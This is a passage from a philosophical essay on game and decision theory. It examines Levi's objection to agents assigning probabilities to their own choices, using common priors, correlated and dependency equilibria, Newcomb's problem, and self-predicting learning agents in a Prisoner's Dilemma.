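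Guarino and Tsakas showed how to test for such a prior using bets that, unlike Levi's bet on *a*, do not give players a new motive, because each bet has the same expected value for a player whichever strategy she picks. At least one common prior meets the condition if and only if there is no bet of this kind that all the players would accept and at least one would expect to gain from.

The theorem therefore doesn't require players to assign probabilities to their own acts, which answers Rabinowicz's question. It still requires the players' beliefs to fit a single probability distribution, and their being rational does not ensure that they do.

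The players might instead have held the prior before they began to deliberate. Levi allows such early predictions, so on Monday Row can have a probability of 2/3 for playing Top on Tuesday. On Tuesday she learns that the state is α or β, starts to deliberate and gives up that probability. She can keep her probability of one half that Column will play Left, because once she has her information, her own choice gives her no further evidence about Column. She can still compare 4 with 3.5, and the theorem still holds. But we now need a reason to think that Row and Column had the same prior on Monday. If they did not, Aumann would have to explain the difference by information they had received even earlier, and there may never have been a time when they had the same information.

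The prior might instead be about a mediator's cards. Row then gives probability 2/3 to being told to play Top, and hearing a recommendation is not an act. Once she has heard it, she needs to know only how likely it is that Column was told to play Left, and whether Column will obey. This interpretation fits Levi's view well, and players who have seen the cards have a good reason to share the prior.

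The players can agree about the cards without agreeing about how each of them will act. Row might expect Column to ignore the mediator and play Left, in which case she should play Bottom whatever she hears. Column might expect Row to play Top regardless, and so play Right. They then crash, although each has chosen the best action given her beliefs, and each can even think that the other is rational. Given the cards, it is rational to obey if you expect the other player to obey, but it does not follow that rational players will expect this.

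### Why should players share a prior?

Aumann acknowledged that the common prior was the one part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach. Without it, he could show only that players reach a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is best according to her own prior. He used a zero-sum game to show how little this condition rules out. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are the negatives of these.

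| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Row can guarantee herself 1 by playing Top, and Column can hold her to 1 by playing Left. The only correlated equilibrium is for them to play Top and Left. Suppose each player's prior rules out both Top and Left. Row gives probability 1/3 to each of the two combinations in which she wins 9, and 1/6 to each of the two in which she loses 9. Column reverses these probabilities.

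When Row plays Middle, she thinks that Column will play Centre with probability 2/3, so she expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3. Top would give her only 2 and Bottom would give her −3. Each player thinks that she will outguess the other, so Column also expects to win 3, even though one player can win only what the other loses.

Aumann adds that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), a subjective correlated equilibrium can bring both players' expected payoffs as close as we like to their maximum. In Chicken, two drivers who are each confident that the other will swerve can both expect a payoff of almost 7.

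Giving each player her own prior would not satisfy Levi either, because her prior would still assign probabilities to her own actions. In the zero-sum game, for example, Row assigns a probability of one half to playing Middle, and Levi would object to this whether or not Column shares her prior.

Aumann's main argument for a common prior is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He points out that we ask experts for advice about probabilities but not about what our tastes should be. He also notes that economists assume common priors almost everywhere, though this is better evidence that the assumption is useful than that rational people must satisfy it.

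In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) argues that neither of two ways to interpret the model supports Aumann's conclusion. The model may simply represent the players' present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. There is then no earlier stage at which they held a prior, and Gul thinks that assuming a common prior is meaningless. If there really was an earlier stage, the assumption is meaningful, but Bayesian principles don't support it. On this second interpretation, Gul also calls it problematic for players to have beliefs about their own actions, which brings him close to Levi. His claim that the assumption is meaningless on the first interpretation seems too strong, since Guarino and Tsakas can ask whether a common prior fits the players' present beliefs without supposing that anyone ever held it.

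Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. Hédoin (2016) sets out the reply in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule when they learn more, then they have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the first condition is more or less the common prior assumption itself, so the argument will persuade only people who already accept that assumption. A hypothetical stage also does no more to answer Levi's objection than the observer's prior did, because no player actually made a prediction at that stage.

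Hédoin adds an argument that supports Kadane and Larkey. Even if there were agreed criteria for choosing a rational prior, Ann should use them to predict Bob only if she believes that he uses them too, and whether he does is a question about Bob. Hédoin suggests that players may share priors because they belong to the same community.

He also offers a substitute for the common prior, based on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. If players draw the same conclusions from their situation and expect each other to do so, we can model them with a common prior. Hédoin says this avoids prior beliefs about one's own actions. But in his construction each player comes to think it more likely than not that everyone, including herself, will perform a particular action. Row would therefore have to think it likely that she will do her part, which again conflicts with the strong thesis.

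### Betting against the group

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) derive a common prior instead of assuming one. They imagine an observer who bets with all the players. If Row chooses Middle, she presumably prefers its payoffs to Top's. She should then accept a bet that pays her Middle's payoff minus Top's if she plays Middle.

Aumann's zero-sum game, which they do not discuss, shows how the observer can profit. When Row plays Middle, this bet pays her 9 − 2 = 7 if Column plays Centre and costs her 9 + 2 = 11 if Column plays Right. Row thinks Centre twice as likely as Right, so she expects to gain 1. When Column plays Centre, a similar bet comparing Centre with Left costs her 11 if Row plays Middle and pays her 7 if Row plays Bottom, and she also expects to gain 1. But if Row plays Middle and Column plays Centre, Row wins 7, Column loses 11 and the observer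 keeps 4. With similar bets for Bottom and Right, the observer makes a profit at every combination except Top and Left, where no money changes hands.

Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if the observer cannot choose a set of bets that makes a profit at that outcome without risking a loss at any other. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid such losses therefore act as if they had a common prior.

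These bets do not require Row to have a probability for her own act. Her bet is off unless she plays Middle, and its payoff then depends only on what Column does. The bet therefore measures what she would believe about Column if she played Middle, and Levi allows conditional probabilities of this kind. The observer puts the stakes in sealed envelopes, one for each action, and the players open them only after they have chosen, so a player cannot pick an action because its stakes are attractive.

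In another version, the players commit in advance to let their actions depend on signals, and the bets are about states they do not control. Levi might object to the commitment, since he denied that people can settle now what they will choose later, but he would not object to the bets.

The theorem's distribution assigns probabilities to Row's actions, but no one, including Row, has to believe it. The theorem is therefore a better answer to Levi than Aumann's own defence, though it establishes less. In Chicken it excludes no combination of actions, because the randomised Nash equilibrium gives every combination some probability, including 1/9 for the crash. The outcome is therefore jointly coherent even if the drivers crash because each wrongly expected the other to swerve.

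It is also unclear why a player should care about joint coherence. Nau and McCardle present it as an extension of the rule that a rational person should not accept a sure loss. But when Row plays Middle and Column plays Centre, Row wins 9 in the game and another 7 from the observer. Column pays for all of it. The two of them lose money as a group, but that gives Row no reason to regret her choice.

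## Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma: agents that predict their own choices

Suppose Row and Column are two copies of one computer program, and each has to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. In a correlated equilibrium, Row asks what she would gain by switching while Column's action stays the same. This may be the wrong question when Column is a copy of her.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
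|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Row gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Column does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each.

Row thinks Column will probably do what she does. If she cooperates, he cooperates with probability 0.9, and if she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.1. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. She should therefore cooperate according to evidential decision theory, which weights the value of each result of an act by its probability given that act.

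A ban on self-prediction does not rule out this reasoning. Levi wrote in 2007 that his thesis is compatible with the versions of expected utility theory that use the probabilities of consequences given acts. Row has used only these probabilities and hasn't needed one for her own cooperation.

### How Row's own probability gets in

Suppose Row also assigns probabilities to her own choice given Column's. She cooperates with probability 0.9 if he cooperates and 0.1 if he defects. Rabinowicz shows that four such conditional probabilities are enough to fix how likely each player is to cooperate. Each player's overall probability of cooperating is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the other player is to cooperate or defect. This gives two equations in *r*, Row's overall probability of cooperating, and *c*, Column's.

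*r* = 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)

*c* = 0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*)

The equations simplify to *r* = 0.1 + 0.8*c* and *c* = 0.1 + 0.8*r*. Substituting the second into the first gives *r* = 0.18 + 0.64*r*, so *r* = 0.5. Row is therefore committed to a probability for her own act, which the strong thesis forbids.

Levi can avoid this by denying Row the reverse probabilities. Rabinowicz accepts such gaps in an agent's probabilities, provided they could be filled consistently. But the gap is harder to defend when the players are copies. If Row merely thinks that she and Column are equally likely to cooperate, then *r* = *c*, and the second equation alone gives 0.5. Levi has to say that Row may not make this comparison until she has decided.

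Levi rejected Newcomb's problem, as usually described, for the same reason. He took the description to give the probability of an act given a prediction, which is how often the predictor is right. To compare her options, the agent needs the probability of a prediction given an act. She can calculate this only if she also assigns a probability to each prediction, and doing so fixes the probabilities of her own acts.

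Suppose that nine in ten predictions of each kind come true. If the predictor is equally likely to make either prediction, the chance that it foresaw a one-boxer's choice is 0.9. If it predicts one-boxing only 5% of the time, that chance is 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. On Levi's view, a deliberating agent should not assign either of these starting probabilities to the prediction, so she does not face a proper decision problem.

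The description can be repaired by stipulating, as Neal (2026) does in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, that the predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. Neal notes that Levi had raised a similar difficulty in 1975, when he pointed out that a predictor can be right almost every time simply because almost everyone makes the same choice. With Neal's stipulation, the agent has the probabilities she needs from the start, as Row did with 0.9 and 0.1, so Levi's objection is to one way of specifying the problem.

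### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Levi adopted Spohn's argument that act probabilities are useless, but Spohn later based a theory of games on distributions that contain them, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003) and *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which every action with positive probability is best for the player who takes it, given what the others are likely to do if she takes it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues restate this definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

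The distribution with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 fails this test, because Row defects half the time although defecting is worth only 1.2. If we replace 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.75 and 0.25, both acts are worth 1.5 and the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. Certain mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and so is certain mutual cooperation if defecting would be a sign that the other player defects too.

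Spohn supports the strong thesis, and players who obey it can still be in a dependency equilibrium. When Row compares her acts, she uses only probabilities for Column's action given her own, which the thesis allows. The probabilities of her own acts serve only to identify which acts have to be best, and a theorist can do that for her. But players who obey the thesis can't know which dependency equilibrium they are in while they deliberate, because knowing the whole distribution would give Row a probability for her own act.

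Spohn defended the concept with a "reflexive decision theory", which allows for causal links between the players' decision processes. An agent who models the causes of her own decision seems to need probabilities for it, which is hard to reconcile with Spohn's 1977 position unless she sets them aside when she chooses. Neal reports that by 2011 Spohn regarded the choice in Newcomb's problem as made before the prediction, on the grounds that deliberation only reveals a view the agent already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. This objection is good for people but weaker for two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs, because their program also determines how they will reconsider.

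### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, apply similar ideas to artificial agents that learn. They do not cite Levi, so the comparisons with him below are not theirs.

A standard learning agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy, the rule by which it chooses, as separate from it. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the environment and the agent's policy. They predict their own actions along with their observations, and treat each action they take as evidence about which universe they are in.

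We can adapt an example from the paper's appendix to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row considers two universes equally likely. In one, each program cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each does so with probability 0.1. Within each universe the two choices are independent. If Row cooperates, she is probably in the first universe, so Column cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, the probability is 0.18. Her expected payoff is therefore 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting. If she ignored the evidence from her own act, she would expect Column to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way, and her expected payoff would be 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

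Once Row has the figures of 0.82 and 0.18, she can ignore her prediction of her own action. Meulemans and colleagues say their agents can do the same when computing a best response, and Levi and Spohn would agree. But Row derived these figures from her probabilities for the two universes and for cooperating in each, which together imply that she will cooperate with probability 0.5. Her act probabilities are therefore part of the calculation that produces the figures she uses. Levi would let her use 0.82 but not derive it this way, because the universes are correlated with her act and he would not let her assign probabilities to them at all.

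#### Acts that the agent is certain not to take

The probability of an observation given an act is normally a ratio with the probability of the act as its denominator, so it is undefined if the act has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history, and every action after it, a positive probability. This amounts to Rabinowicz's version of the weak thesis, though they adopt it for mathematical reasons.

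An agent that always cooperates will still approach certainty that it cooperates. To handle the limit, where defecting has probability zero, they take a sequence of beliefs that each leave some uncertainty and that converge on the final belief. The probabilities conditional on a zero-probability act are the limits of the corresponding probabilities in the sequence. They call this a conditional completion. For example, Row might give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, and let ε shrink to zero. At every step, the probability that Column defects given that Row defects is 1, so it is also 1 in the limit.

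They can then define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including their completion, and those beliefs match the probabilities of what actually happens. Mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium in the example, because Row expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and both players do cooperate.

Levi would say here that if Row is certain she will cooperate, she has no choice left. But he allowed that an option can have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. If defecting is such an option, the equilibrium satisfies his weak thesis and violates only the strong one.

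The completion itself is a more serious problem. Suppose the small probability ε had been assigned to Row defecting while Column cooperates. The series would converge on the same certainty of mutual cooperation, but Row would now expect 3 from defecting, so cooperating would no longer be a best response. She cannot learn from play which completion is right, because she never defects. The equilibrium does rule out some outcomes, such as Row cooperating while Column defects, since she would get 0 and defecting would give her at least 1. But when agents also have to learn what their payoffs are, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief.

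#### Learning to cooperate

Their convergence theorem concerns a game that the same agents repeat forever, knowing their own payoffs and seeing all past actions. Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, which must contain both a grain of uncertainty and a "grain of truth". The second condition means that the agent gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This holds if the agent initially considered the actual universe, with itself in it, possible. Under these conditions, for any margin of error ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an equilibrium of this kind, except that the beliefs may be off by up to ε.

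The theorem does not imply that the agents will cooperate, so Meulemans and colleagues give a separate example of cooperation. It is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies as its own.

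Cooperating raises Row's payoff from 1 to 2 if Column is a copy, and lowers it by 1 if he is not. She should therefore cooperate when she thinks he is more likely than not to be a copy. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have acted as both have acted so far. Given those actions, the probability that Column is a copy is α/(α + (1 − α)*m*), which is above one half when α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*).

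Suppose α is 0.3. At the start *m* is 1, so Row and her copy both defect. If 60% of the pool would defect in the first round, their probability of facing a copy rises to about 0.42, and they defect again. If 40% of the pool would defect in both rounds, it rises to about 0.52. They cooperate from then on, because further matches never make a copy less likely. But if half the pool would defect in every round, the probability never gets above 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, and they never cooperate. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on how likely they initially thought a copy was. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be high because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe.

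Levi's Row could reason in much the same way. She may use probabilities for what she and Column did in earlier rounds, and her present act does not affect how likely he is to be a copy. Once she has that probability, she needs to know only that a copy would do whatever she does. She doesn't need to know how likely she is to cooperate now. The cooperation in this example comes from the correlation between the players, and self-prediction is one way to represent that correlation. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents with separate beliefs about their environment can also learn to cooperate, if they give enough weight to the false hypothesis that the environment copies their actions.

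They also prove that agents with a grain of truth exist mathematically, even when the universes they consider contain other such agents. No computer could run these agents exactly, and they must all use the same idealised oracle. Still, the proof shows that an agent can predict itself without contradiction, a point Levi had conceded by 2007.

### When self-prediction helps, and when it fails

Rabinowicz suggested that act probabilities could save an agent effort. If an option looks unattractive at first and she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she can spend less time on it. This is sensible, though a prediction made before she began to deliberate would work as well, and Levi allows such predictions. She might also neglect a good option only because she expected not to choose it.

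His other example is Death in Damascus (Gibbard and Harper 1978). A man can stay where he is or flee to another town, and Death, who predicts people's choices well, is waiting in one of the two places. Suppose Death is right nine times in ten whichever choice the man makes. If the man thinks he will flee with probability 0.7, he should think that Death is in the other town with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which gives him a reason to stay. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, Death is more likely to be where he is, which gives him a reason to flee.

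Rabinowicz uses act probabilities to explain this wavering. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation unfolds, and that no adequate theory of that exists. The man also may not need these probabilities to choose well. His chance of survival is 0.1 given either act, so on Levi's approach the two options tie and he can take either.

Self-prediction can remove the reason to cooperate. As Rabinowicz recounts, Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that an agent in Newcomb's problem learns about her inclinations as she deliberates. Once she knows them, she learns little more about the prediction from her act, and evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory. Similarly, if Row already knew how inclined her program was to cooperate, she might learn nothing new about Column from her actual choice. Neal rules this out for Newcomb's problem by stipulating that nothing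 the agent knows, including an initial inclination, affects how likely the predictor is to be right given her choice. Whether real copies meet that condition depends on how much they can learn about themselves.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) describes a case in which prediction fails. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy when they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel who does an action if someone gives it a probability below 50%, and otherwise doesn't. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer. Either the machine is wrong or Bob fails to rebel. Askell compares this to the halting problem, in which a contradiction follows from assuming that a program can predict whether any program will stop. She concludes that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about him.

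This conclusion is weaker than Levi's in that it allows many accurate self-predictions, but stronger in that it also covers predictions by other people. Bob could play both parts by predicting his own choice and then doing the opposite. Askell thinks it is more plausible in this case that Bob might be unable to rebel, because he may not be able to avoid accurately predicting his action after he forms an intention and before he acts on it.

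Joyce's remark that an act's probability should not figure in its expected utility does not resolve Bob's case. As Askell points out, if Bob enjoys defying predictions, the prediction gives him a good reason to act. But the problem comes from Bob's sharp rule. If he tossed a coin whenever the prediction was exactly 50%, that prediction would be correct. Meulemans and colleagues use randomisation in a similar way to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. Row does not enjoy defying predictions, so Askell's argument gives her no reason to stop predicting herself.

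### The case for defecting

Even if Row can predict herself, she may have good reason to defect. Let *q* be the probability that Column cooperates. A causal decision theorist holds *q* fixed while comparing Row's acts, because neither act affects what Column does. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is. Levi complained that causal decision theory gives agents probabilities for events correlated with their acts, but this argument works without a value for *q*. His thesis therefore does not settle whether Row should cooperate.

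Neal argues for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, on the usual assumptions about the players' motives. He considers it analogous to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem. In realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, he says, the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is good but far from perfect. He thinks people should clearly take both boxes in these versions, because the boxes are already filled.

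He makes an exception for a predictor that is almost never wrong, which he thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. Someone making the choice therefore cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the box, so even under causal decision theory she should take only that box.

Two copies of a program are not such a case, though they may look like one, because neither copy's choice brings about the other's. Even if Row does not know which of the two players she is, defecting adds 1 to her own payoff and takes 2 from the other copy's. If she cared about both payoffs equally, that would be a reason to cooperate, but she would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
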